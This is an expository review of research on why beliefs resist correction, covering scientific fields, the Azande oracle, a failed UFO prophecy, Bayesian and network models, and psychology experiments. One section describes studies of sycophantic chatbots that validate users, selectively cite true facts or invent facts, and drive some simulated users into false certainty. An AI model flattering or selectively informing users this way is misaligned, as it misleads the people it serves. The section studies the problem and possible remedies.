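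| Papers in the subfield | Change relative to the comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5% (imprecise) |
| The star's past collaborators | −21% |
| Everyone else | +9% |
| Everyone else, papers among the most-cited 1% | +38% |
| Everyone else, papers in the least-cited quarter | −3% (imprecise) |

Most of the growth came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. The effect grew over time and appeared after both sudden and expected deaths, so succession plans made by the stars are unlikely to explain it.

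In their last five years, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that review applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals, so few could have used these positions to keep rivals out. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging such a prominent figure deterred outsiders. This fits the larger rise in the subfields of the more highly cited stars (about 13% against 4%). Collaborators may have kept outsiders out of some fields after a star's death. Where more of them sat on grant panels, outsiders brought no growth, though this is a correlation in a small part of the sample.

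Azoulay and colleagues counted papers and grants, so their results don't measure what scientists believed. They found no sign that the newcomers overturned their predecessors' ideas. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, whereas Planck's complaint was about old scientists. The study is good evidence that a field can resist new approaches even if nobody in it is especially stubborn, because the people who would have brought them stay away.

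### The poison oracle

Outside science, the classic account of a closed system of belief is *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) by E. E. Evans-Pritchard, a British anthropologist who lived among the Azande of what is now South Sudan in the late 1920s. He described how they consulted an oracle about illness, adultery and witchcraft by giving poison to a chicken and asking, for example, that it die if a certain man was guilty. They then had to confirm the verdict by poisoning a second chicken and asking that it survive if he was guilty.

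This is a real test, and it must often have failed. If the poison killed half of all chickens regardless of the question, a quarter of consultations would confirm guilt, a quarter would confirm innocence, and half would give contradictory results. The Azande explained contradictions by saying that someone had gathered the wrong poison or broken a taboo, or that a witch had interfered. They also tended to ask questions whose answers they couldn't easily check. Evans-Pritchard found that they reasoned well and suspected many witch doctors of cheating, but their doubts about a particular practitioner or batch of poison rested on beliefs about witchcraft that they didn't question. He used the oracle to run his own household and found it as satisfactory as any other method.

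Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the Azande in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) to explain how such a system keeps its stability. He named three devices:

- **Circularity.** People answer each objection with other parts of the system, and later defend those parts with the belief they have just rescued. Witchcraft explains why the oracle failed, and the oracle finds the witch.
- **A reserve of further explanations.** If the usual answers run out, the system's concepts readily yield more, as astronomers once added epicycles to the orbits of the planets.
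- **Suppressed nucleation.** A rival idea needs several pieces of evidence to take hold together. People who dismiss each piece as it comes never have enough of them at once to form an alternative.

In this scheme, reinforcing a belief makes it resistant to correction. Polanyi thought the same devices were at work in science, and he had experienced them himself. Colleagues had rejected his theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, which later turned out to be largely right. He still defended the devices because he thought science couldn't function if researchers took every unorthodox claim seriously.

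Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman's *How Convenient!* (2012) examines how belief systems come to have defences against criticism. Some include an explanation of why people will criticise them. A psychoanalyst, for instance, can interpret a patient's disagreement as resistance, and so as support for the diagnosis. Boudry and Braeckman draw on psychological research suggesting that people want to feel objective and can't simply believe what they like. A system that supplies a plausible answer to each objection lets them keep the belief and still feel objective. Nobody needs to have designed such a system, since those without these answers may have lost their followers at the first failure.

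That would explain why so many surviving systems have escape clauses, but Boudry and Braeckman draw their evidence from systems that survived. Testing the explanation would require records of systems that lacked such clauses and died out. The Azande case also has a rival explanation. Azande princes used oracles to settle legal disputes, so a man who rejected oracles would have had trouble bringing or answering a case. The practice could have lasted because it was useful as an institution, even if the beliefs had supported one another less well.

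### When Prophecy Fails

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group under false pretences, along with paid observers. They expected that when the prophecy failed, committed believers who had one another's support would keep their faith and seek converts for reassurance. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that this had happened. Early on the 21st, when no saucer had come, Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. The group, which had avoided the press, then began calling newspapers. Festinger used the case in his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their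 beliefs or actions conflict and try to reduce it.

In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) disputes nearly all of the book after comparing it with the researchers' newly available notes and with UFO magazines of the time.

The group had sought converts for months. Messages in the spring of 1954 told Martin to spread the news, and that September Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of her main followers, got a letter about the prophecy into a magazine, although the book says no publication printed it. Kelly also shows that the book interprets similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining their beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant, and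 the book presents this as a sign of how hard the group was now recruiting.

The researchers also influenced the group they had come to observe. One observer told the group about a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation. Martin told Riecken that he was the favourite son of "the Most God". On the night the prophecy failed, Riecken criticised her first explanation and walked out, then came back and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message announcing that the flood had been cancelled.

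These parts of Kelly's case are strong because much of the evidence comes from the researchers themselves. His claim that belief simply died is less convincing. The group did break up, and neither Martin nor the Laugheads seem to have promoted the prophecy later. But his main evidence that Martin recanted is that she told a magazine she hadn't really expected saucermen to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested to the same magazine that perhaps "our spirits" had been lifted. Those remarks could be admissions of error or the kind of reinterpretation that Festinger had predicted. Kelly has little evidence about most of the other members. The news site The Debrief, quoted by the blog SocraticGadfly (2025), also notes that not everyone thinks his paper completely overturns the older research.

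Part of the disagreement is about which belief failed. *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article on ancient oracles and modern prophecy, argues that events can refute only a particular interpretation of a prophecy. Martin and the Laugheads stopped believing in the flood but went on believing in messages from aliens. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because they had held such beliefs before they met and because Festinger's team had claimed that the prophecy itself survived. He is right about what the team claimed, but in Lakatos's terms, Martin and the Laugheads gave up part of the protective belt of secondary beliefs and kept the core. That is a more ordinary kind of resistance than Festinger's book described.

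### The cases nobody wrote down

Later studies of other groups mostly did not find what Festinger's team had reported. Kelly lists studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses in which failed predictions either did not increase recruitment or reduced it. Some scholars of religion still hold that groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly found that of five cases in one influential review, two groups had disintegrated at once, a third had lost many members, and the fate of a fourth could not be verified.

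He blames survivorship bias. Suppose 100 groups predict the end of the world, 90 collapse within a year and 10 survive. A historian who finds every survivor but only one in ten of the others will have 19 cases and a survival rate of 53%, when the true rate is 10%. Finding more cases in the same way wouldn't correct the error. Festinger's team avoided this bias by choosing their group before the predicted date of the flood, but a single group full of observers can't establish a survival rate.

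Histories of science have a similar bias. Wegener is famous because he was broadly right, so his story makes resistance look like a mistake. S. Warren Carey, an Australian geologist, defended continental drift when it was unpopular, then argued that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. Most geologists were right to resist that second idea. To learn how often resistance protects an error, a historian would need a list of rejected ideas chosen without regard to whether they proved right, including the many that are now forgotten.

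## Mathematical models of beliefs that support themselves

Historical cases rarely show whether people kept a belief out of stubbornness or for good reasons. A mathematical model avoids this problem because the modeler specifies how people reason and then works out what they will end up believing. The models below cover a single failed prediction, a set of linked beliefs, and a chatbot that agrees too readily. In the first and last, people follow the rules of probability exactly, yet some still keep a false belief or adopt a new false one.

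### Dividing the blame for a failed prediction

Lakatos thought that scientists protect the core of a theory by giving up the auxiliary assumptions around it. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2019) argued that perfectly rational people would often do the same. (He is not the Gershman who compared witchcraft beliefs between countries.) His model uses Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

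In an invented example, someone is 90% sure that a friend always keeps her appointments and, independently, 60% sure that they have her correct phone number. They text her a time and place, and she doesn't come. If both beliefs were true, she would certainly have come. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that otherwise she certainly wouldn't have.

| Friend keeps appointments | Number is right | Before | After |
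|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 54% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 36% | 78% |
| No | Yes | 6% | 13% |
| No | No | 4% | 9% |

Her absence rules out the first row. The other three rows made up 46% of the probability and must now make up all of it, so dividing each by 0.46 gives its new value. Confidence in the friend falls from 90% to 78%, while confidence in the number falls from 60% to 13%. The belief that started out weaker falls much further, even though nobody has reasoned badly or wanted to think well of the friend.

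The calculation doesn't distinguish core beliefs from auxiliary ones. If the person had been 95% sure of the number, the same missed appointment would have cut their confidence in the friend to 31% and in the number to 66%. So anyone who wants a failure to count against a core belief should check the auxiliary assumption separately. Gershman describes a dispute from the 1920s that ended with such a check. Two laboratories ran similar experiments with radioactive material, but only the assistants in Pettersson's laboratory reported the flashes that would reveal charged particles. James Chadwick, who worked with Pettersson's rival Rutherford, showed that these assistants reported flashes just as often when the apparatus couldn't have produced any particles.

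The effect of repeated failures depends on whether one excuse can explain them all. If the person keeps texting the same number, their confidence in the friend stays at 78% however many appointments she misses, because a wrong number would explain all the absences. If they instead use a new method each time, and are 60% sure that each one works, every absence multiplies the odds that she is reliable by 0.4, and their confidence falls to 59% after the second absence and 37% after the third. A belief that officials always lie is like the wrong number, because anyone who finds it plausible to begin with can use it to explain every later denial without assuming anything new.

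The result depends heavily on what Gershman calls the consistency assumption, which is that the core belief fully accounts for what people saw once they drop the auxiliary. Suppose instead that a reliable friend would probably have heard about the meeting from somebody else, and so had only a 10% chance of staying away even with the wrong number. Confidence in her would then fall to 26%.

Gershman defends the assumption with evidence that people consider only a few explanations at a time and expect causes to work reliably. For example, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. He also cites a study that found that people prefer reliable causes but did not find that they prefer few causes.

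In an experiment by Gershman and his colleagues, volunteers played prospectors choosing between two gold mines. The researchers told some that a tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. A Bayesian should learn less from an outcome that somebody may have planted. The volunteers adjusted in this direction, though overall they still learned more from good news than from bad. This supports the idea that people discount evidence when they have another explanation for it, but the experiment did not test beliefs that people had held for years. Gershman accepts that wishful thinking could explain many of the same findings, and he considers it an open question whether people are rational in this way.

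### Beliefs as links between concepts

Gershman's example has only two beliefs, but people's views on a contested subject usually involve many more. *Collective Dynamics of Belief Evolution under Cognitive Coherence and Social Conformity* (Rodriguez, Bollen and Ahn, 2015) represents a mind as a belief network, in which each belief is a link between two concepts. A link is either positive (the concepts go together) or negative (they don't).

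One paper measures how well the links between concepts fit together by using triads, which are groups of three concepts. Each link is positive or negative, and a triad is stable if its three signs multiply to a positive. Its example is Alice, a football fan whose favourite team, the Eagles, has been accused of match-fixing. She links the Eagles with both football and match-fixing, but she thinks match-fixing has no place in football. Two positives and a negative multiply to a negative, so the triad is unstable. Alice can make it stable by reversing any one of the links, for instance by deciding that the accusation is false.

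The network's internal energy is the number of unstable triads minus the number of stable ones, divided by the total number of triads. The term comes from physics, where systems tend to settle into low-energy states. A fully coherent network has an energy of −1, and one in which every triad is unstable has an energy of +1.

In an invented example, a person thinks that a drug, its maker, the regulator, the doctors who prescribe it and fraud all go together. These five concepts make ten links and ten triads, and all the triads are stable. A fact-checker then convinces the person that the doctors are honest, which reverses the link between doctors and fraud. The three triads that contain this link become unstable. In one of them, the doctors still go with the maker and the maker still goes with fraud, but the doctors no longer go with fraud. The table shows what happens as the person clears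 the drug, its maker and the regulator of fraud as well.

| Links to fraud reversed | Unstable triads (of 10) | Internal energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.0 |

The last row is as coherent as the first. The drug, the maker, the regulator and the doctors now form one camp, with fraud outside it. Someone who has cleared only two of the four of fraud has less coherent beliefs than someone who has cleared none or all of them. Only 16 of the 1,024 ways to assign signs to ten links are fully coherent. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) explains that in each of these, either all the links are positive or the concepts split into two camps with negative links between them. Energy doesn't depend on whether the beliefs are true, so a set of false beliefs about the drug has the same energy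 as an equally coherent set of true ones.

People in the model also like to agree with their acquaintances. Each person has a social energy, which is lower the more their links match their acquaintances' links. Their total energy is the internal energy times a weight *J*, for coherence, plus the social energy times a weight *I*, for peer influence. At each step, one person sends a randomly chosen link to an acquaintance, who accepts it if it would lower their own total energy. If it would raise that energy by Δ, the acquaintance accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/*T*), where *T* measures how susceptible people are.

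If *J* is five times *T* and there is no peer influence, the person with the theory about the drug has about a 5% chance of accepting the first correction when they hear it. If they accept it, they have a 37% chance of accepting the second, and if they accept that too, they are certain to accept the third and fourth. But if they have accepted only the first correction and somebody repeats the old claim, they are certain to believe the old claim again. Once they have accepted all four corrections, the same barrier protects the new beliefs.

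Peer influence can get people over the barrier, but it has to be strong. If someone has as many acquaintances as anyone in the network, and all those acquaintances have accepted the first correction, accepting it lowers that person's total energy only if *I* is more than three times *J*.

This may explain why correcting claims one at a time can fail where replacing the whole account would last. Rodriguez and colleagues did not simulate wholesale correction, though, because people in their model send one link at a time. The barrier to piecemeal change also depends on their assumption that every concept is linked to every other. A link that belongs to no triad can change without disturbing the rest of the network. If Laudan was right that scientists can change their theories, methods and aims separately, then a scientific community resembles a network with many links missing, and piecemeal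 change should be easier.

### How coherent beliefs spread

Rodriguez and colleagues simulated societies of 10,000 people with an average of five acquaintances each. In one society, everybody began with the same incoherent beliefs. After 1% of the population received random beliefs instead, the society abandoned its consensus and settled on a different, more coherent one, so agreement alone had not made the first consensus stable.

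In another simulation, everybody began with the same coherent beliefs, and the researchers added zealots, who never change their minds but keep trying to convert others. Converting the whole society took about half as many zealots when their beliefs were coherent as when they were incoherent, because converts to an incoherent system kept leaving it. A third simulation put a small cult beside a large mainstream community. The cult survived if its members had little contact with outsiders, and could survive even complete mixing if they gave enough weight to coherence. In these simulations, beliefs that reinforce each other spread more easily and resist change because the models assume that people prefer coherent beliefs. The simulations work out the consequences of that assumption but don't test whether it is true of real people.

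*Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (Aiyappa, Flammini and Ahn, 2024) uses a later version of the model in which links can vary in strength. It simulates one person among 39 acquaintances with fixed beliefs. If the person's beliefs were incoherent, a few acquaintances with a coherent alternative were often enough to convert them. If the person's beliefs were already coherent, conversion was rare until many acquaintances held the alternative, and then became much more likely. The same idea can therefore spread easily among people with incoherent beliefs but require repeated exposure to spread among people with coherent ones.

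*Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021) fitted a related model to survey data. Its points are beliefs rather than concepts, and its energy depends on pairs of beliefs rather than triads. The survey followed 979 Americans who had some doubts about either genetically modified food or childhood vaccines. Participants answered questions about their own views and about what they thought doctors, scientists, family and others believed. Most then read a message about the scientific evidence that the food or vaccines were safe and answered the same questions again.

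People whose beliefs fitted together badly at the start changed their minds more, as the model predicts. But the correlations were only 0.12 for food and 0.16 for vaccines, so the initial misfit accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much people changed. It also didn't predict which way they changed. On average, 46% of participants moved towards accepting the technology and 42% moved away from it, although every message said it was safe.

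Beliefs were also more coherent after the message than before, but Dalege and van der Does left the control groups out of this comparison, so the improvement may have come partly from answering the same questions twice. They expected people with high-energy networks to report more discomfort, but found this only among participants with fairly positive views. Their results modestly support the idea that incoherent beliefs are easier to move. The study didn't test for the barrier halfway through a change, which would require asking people repeatedly while they were changing their minds.

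Vaccario and colleagues reviewed research on stable triads in many kinds of network, including beliefs, friendships, and alliances between countries. They concluded that the evidence is strongest for single triads and weakest for the coherence of whole systems. The simulated societies depend on the coherence of whole systems.

### A chatbot that validates the user

Chatbots have a tendency called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users whatever the evidence. Some users have become convinced of outlandish ideas over long exchanges with a chatbot, in what researchers call a delusional spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether sycophancy could cause such a spiral in somebody who reasons perfectly. Their model has no human participants. A simulated user and a chatbot discuss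 a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. A user who is 70% sure of an answer gives that answer 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately collects some facts that bear on the question.
3. The bot replies. An impartial reply reports one of these facts at random. A sycophantic reply is the one that will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and the bot may invent it.
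4. The user revises their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The bot only validates the user's latest opinion and has no view of its own to promote. The main variable is the share of its replies that are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite earlier tests that suggest this share is 50% to 70% for leading chatbots.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. In each conversation, the user starts out 50% sure of a false answer and talks with the bot for 100 rounds. The bot collects two facts per round, each with a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one. The researchers counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the false answer.

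At first, the user assumes that the bot is impartial. The user therefore thinks a reply supporting the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each such reply multiplies the user's odds by 1.5. After twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it, the odds have risen from 1 to about 130, and the user's confidence in the falsehood from 50% to just over 99%. Each reply is weak evidence, but a user whose opinion has been validated is more likely to state it again, and the bot then validates it again.

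With an impartial bot, very few users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood. The share rose with sycophancy, and was clearly higher than with the impartial bot even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic. With a bot that always flattered and could invent facts, half the users ended up sure of the falsehood. Such a bot's replies contain no information about the world, so the answer a user settles on depends on chance in the early rounds.

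Chandra and colleagues also tested a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It misled some users too, but fewer at every level. This comparison separates the effect of validation from the effect of false information, at least in the model.

### Flattery with true facts

As a first remedy, Chandra and colleagues stopped the bot from inventing anything, but the bot was still sycophantic and could choose which of its two facts to mention. The restriction lowered the number of spirals but didn't eliminate them.

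To see why, suppose the bot always flatters and use their parameters. If the user states the falsehood, the bot supports it unless both facts favour the truth. That happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5), so the bot supports the falsehood in the other 64% of such rounds. If the user states the truth, the bot supports the falsehood only when both facts do, which happens 16% of the time (2/5 × 2/5). If a user believes the falsehood with probability *p*, the next reply therefore supports it with probability 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), or 0.16 + 0.48*p*.

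| Belief in the falsehood | Chance that an impartial reply supports it | Chance that a truthful, flattering reply supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 71% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% |
| 99% | 40% | 64% |

The tipping point is about 71%. Above it, the next reply is more likely to push the user towards the falsehood than towards the truth, although everything the bot says is true. (This measures movement in odds. The user's average probability starts to rise only above about 86%, because near certainty a step forward adds fewer percentage points than a step back removes.)

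A user who starts out 50% sure of the falsehood is initially no worse off than with an impartial bot, and below 50% flattery helps them find the truth. But an unlucky start with three more replies for the falsehood than against it brings the user to 77%, past the tipping point. If conversations could go on forever, about 15% of users would at some point become 99% sure of the falsehood, compared with about 0.8% with an impartial bot. Both figures are calculated from the model's parameters rather than taken from simulations, and a limit of 100 rounds would lower them.

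How misleading a truthful bot can be depends heavily on how many facts it can choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two for convenience, but a real chatbot has far more. With ten facts per round, a truthful bot could find one that supported the falsehood in 99% of rounds. The tipping point would then fall to about 50%, making the bot almost as misleading as one that made things up. But users in the model never ask for the best counterargument, look anything up or talk to anyone else, all of which would make real users harder to mislead.

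### Warning the user

The other remedy was to tell users that the bot might be sycophantic. The informed user starts by thinking every level of sycophancy is equally likely, and learns about the bot and the question at the same time. If the replies keep matching whatever the user has just said, the user begins to discount them.

Far fewer informed users spiralled, but the warning didn't protect everyone. When the bot could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot. At 60% and above they became rarer again, because users could soon tell that the bot was flattering them. Combining the warning with a bot limited to true facts still left a raised risk when 20% or more of the replies were sycophantic. For informed users, the truthful sycophant was more dangerous than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues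 suggest that a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of flattery to notice.

Probability theory limits how often an informed user, who knows the bot may be sycophantic, can become confident in a false claim. To move from even odds to 99 to 1 in favor of the claim, the user must see replies that are 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. When the claim is false, this can happen in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy the user thought possible. The limit doesn't apply to a user who wrongly assumes that the bot is impartial, because that user miscalculates how likely the replies are.

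The "ideal Bayesians" of the title are therefore ideal only in a limited sense. The users most likely to spiral reason correctly, but from a false assumption about their source that they can't question in the model. In Gershman's terms, they hold the bot's honesty as an auxiliary assumption with 100% confidence, so no evidence can count against it. The result still shows that a spiral doesn't require careless thinking or a wish to believe. Chandra and colleagues add that even a very small increase in risk would affect many people if a billion used chatbots. But their rates depend on parameters they chose for plausibility, and aren't estimates of how often real users spiral.

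In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, by contrast, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) found that mild flattery traps nobody, because they assume that something always pulls the user back towards a baseline. Their model, which also uses no human data, multiplies how strongly the bot echoes the user by how much the user enjoys flattery. In the simplest version, where nothing else favours either answer, the user's confidence in an answer drifts back to 50% if this product is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it settles at one of two stable levels, one on each side of 50%. If the threshold is 1, for example, these levels are about 84% and 16% when the product is 1.5, and about 90% and 10% when it is 2. Chandra and colleagues' user has no baseline to return to and never forgets a reply, so even occasional flattery can add up. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how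 long people remember a chatbot's replies and how much weight they give them, which neither model measures.

### A test with human participants

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) combines a similar Bayesian model with an experiment. In the model, a sycophantic chatbot offers examples that fit the user's current guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. Each user grows more confident, but users as a group get no closer to the truth. This result is related to a theorem about chains of learners.

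In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. Many people guess something like "numbers that go up by two", but the rule was just that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed each participant new sequences, and the participant gave a guess and a confidence rating. The chatbot's instructions differed between five groups of participants.

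| Chatbot's behaviour | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Enthusiastic agreement, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Sequences chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and raised their confidence by a similar amount. Random sequences led to five times as many correct answers. This fits the model, since only the random sequences didn't depend on what the participant or the chatbot had said.

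One comparison fits less well. Sequences that contradicted people's guesses should have helped much more than sequences that confirmed them, but the difference in discovery rates, 14.1% versus 8.4%, could easily be due to chance. A sequence that contradicts one wrong guess may still fit the next, so people may need varied evidence more than contradiction. The confidence results are less certain than the discovery rates because participants dropped out unevenly. About 16% of the random-sequence group gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed.

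The experiment supports the first step of a spiral, in which selected examples leave people surer of a wrong idea. A typical session lasted about five minutes, and participants had no stake in the answer. No participant spent 100 rounds building on an early mistake, so the tipping point and the effect of a warning remain predictions of Chandra and colleagues' model.

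## Laboratory experiments on how single minds hold on to beliefs

Mathematical models start from assumptions about how one person handles evidence. Psychologists have tested such assumptions since the 1940s, either by showing people something that conflicts with what they expect or by giving them a belief and then taking away its support. Unlike historians, researchers using the second method know where the belief should end up. They invented the evidence, so the belief should return to where it started once they tell people this.

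### Trick cards and a missing title

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. Each card appeared for 10 milliseconds and then for longer and longer, up to a full second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row. Students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise normal cards and 114 to recognise miscoloured ones. They had recognised every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but they failed to recognise about a tenth of the miscoloured cards even at a full second.

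All but one of the students at some point saw a trick card as a normal one. They might confidently report the red six of spades as the six of hearts, or as an ordinary black six of spades. Half reported seeing red spades and clubs in a compromise colour, such as purple or brown. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Another grew so confused as to say, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like!"

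The expectation weakened quickly with experience. Students who saw a trick card before anything else needed 360 milliseconds to recognise it. After one earlier trick card they needed 230, and after two or three they needed 84. Practice with normal cards didn't help, so the improvement probably came from learning that cards could be wrong. Bruner and Postman admitted, however, that their design didn't fully separate this from the effect of practice.

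A glimpse is weak evidence, and the students had presumably seen thousands of black spades and no red ones. So a normal card was a sensible first guess, but making the same guess 44 times is harder to defend. The entry *On the Perception of Incongruity* in FORRT's database of replications lists one later test, by Horner and Tung (2011), who concluded that their mixed results did not fit the idea that people resist incongruity. Kuhn's comparison between trick cards and scientific discovery therefore rests on a small study with an uncertain interpretation.

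Expectations also help people understand things. In 1972 the psychologists John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played students a recording that vaguely described a procedure of sorting things into groups, going elsewhere if the facilities were lacking, and not doing too many things at once. Students who knew beforehand that the topic was washing clothes recalled about 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas. Those who never learned the topic recalled 2.8, and those who learned it only afterwards recalled 2.7. Students needed to know the topic while they listened because it let them work out what each vague phrase referred to.

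A wrong title might help readers just as much. Someone who reads dull official memos under the heading "cover-up" could find them easier to follow and remember, even if there was no cover-up. But Bransford and Johnson measured understanding and memory, and a person can understand a story without believing it.

### Explanations that outlast their evidence

Belief perseverance means keeping a belief after losing the evidence that produced it. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, studied it by asking 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers gave them scores unrelated to their answers. The scores were 10, 17 or 24 out of 25, according to *Belief Perseverance*, a page on the persuasion website Changing Minds.

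The researchers then explained that they had assigned the scores at random in advance. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the participants understood and accepted this. The false scores still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do next time. Observers who had watched the task and overheard the explanation also kept their impressions of the participants.

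Participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves when the researchers gave a fuller explanation that described belief perseverance itself. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) reviewed research on undoing the effects of deception in experiments, and they also report that a standard explanation usually leaves some effect behind. Explaining how the false feedback works, or going through it with each person individually, tends to work better.

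One possible reason is that the score prompts thoughts that don't depend on it. A woman who hears that she got 24 right may remember times when she noticed a friend's distress, and she still has those memories after she learns that the score was random.

Anderson and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a belief that was not about the participants. They gave students files on a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, with each man's answers to questions about taking risks. In half the files the successful firefighter preferred risky choices, and in the other half he preferred cautious ones. In the second of two experiments, some students explained in writing the pattern they had found. The researchers then told them that both firefighters were fictitious and that other students had received the opposite pattern.

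All the students then gave their own opinion about real firefighters. They estimated what percentage of good and bad firefighters' answers would be risky, did the same for new questions, and predicted whether new trainees would succeed. If the correction had worked completely, students who had read opposite files would have given the same answers on average. The table shows the gaps that remained, calculated from the published averages.

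| Gap between students who read opposite files | No correction | Correction after writing an explanation | Correction, no explanation written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates about firefighters in general | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Estimates for new questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |
| Predictions about new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

Between 67% and 84% of the gap remained among students who had written an explanation, compared with 15% to 48% among those who hadn't. Each group had only ten students, so these percentages are rough, and the smallest remaining gap could easily be due to chance. The overall effect of writing an explanation was clearer.

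However, every group that wrote an explanation then received the correction, so this experiment can't show whether the writing strengthened the belief beforehand or made the correction less effective.

The explanations were plausible. Students who had read that risk-takers succeed often described a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building while a timid colleague stood by. Students who had read the opposite described someone who weighed the dangers before acting. One student warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", though other students had come to believe that risk-takers did worse.

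Anderson and colleagues accept that this isn't always irrational. Fictitious files can draw someone's attention to a real cause or remind them of real cases, and either would be a good reason to hold a changed opinion. But the students had been assigned their files at random, and the real relationship couldn't be both more positive and more negative than they had originally thought. They seem to have lacked an explanation for the opposite relationship. The explanation that the files had supported continued to support their belief after the files were discredited.

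### The warehouse fire

Psychologists have also studied whether people keep using information they know to be wrong, an effect called continued influence. The standard test is a story about a fire. In Johnson and Seifert (1993), *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, students read a series of short reports about a burning warehouse. An early report says someone had carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet near a short circuit. A later one says the closet was empty. The students then answered questions such as what might have caused the explosions or the toxic fumes, and a coder counted how many answers relied on each cause.

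| What the students read | Answers using paint and gas | Answers using arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, no correction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a report that the closet was empty | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then an empty closet and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| An empty closet from the start, and signs of arson | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The bare denial made almost no difference, although 95% of the students who read it could recall it afterwards. When the denial also named petrol-soaked rags as the cause instead, students gave nearly as few answers about paint and gas as those who had never read about them. But these students still mentioned the paint or gas cylinders directly about three times each, compared with 0.3 times for those who had never read about them.

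The reason is fairly clear from the story. Paint and gas explain the explosions and the fumes, and an empty closet explains neither. A student who rejects the paint and gas can't explain the fire, and when the next question asks about fumes, the paint is still the only answer available. The rags provide another explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues describe belief networks in which a complete alternative is also easier to hold than a system with one link reversed. Chatbots that debunk conspiracy theories can likewise suggest another explanation for whatever evidence the believer brings up.

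Two other findings support this account. In a separate experiment, some students read that a shop across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. Most of them remembered this later, but they averaged only 1.13 answers involving such materials, against 3.40 for students who had read about the closet and then the correction. Remembering the information was not enough to make students use it, because it also had to explain something. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, also found that an immediate correction worked no better than a late one. It should have worked better if the only problem were that people fail to revise conclusions they have already drawn.

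But people can use an idea to answer a question without believing it. When Johnson and Seifert directly asked students in the separate experiment what was responsible for the fire, only 13% blamed the paint and gas. Some of the others who used the idea may have been guessing what the questioner wanted, or trying to make sense of an incomplete story. Some readers may also doubt the correction, and they have some reason to if the police have just misinformed them.

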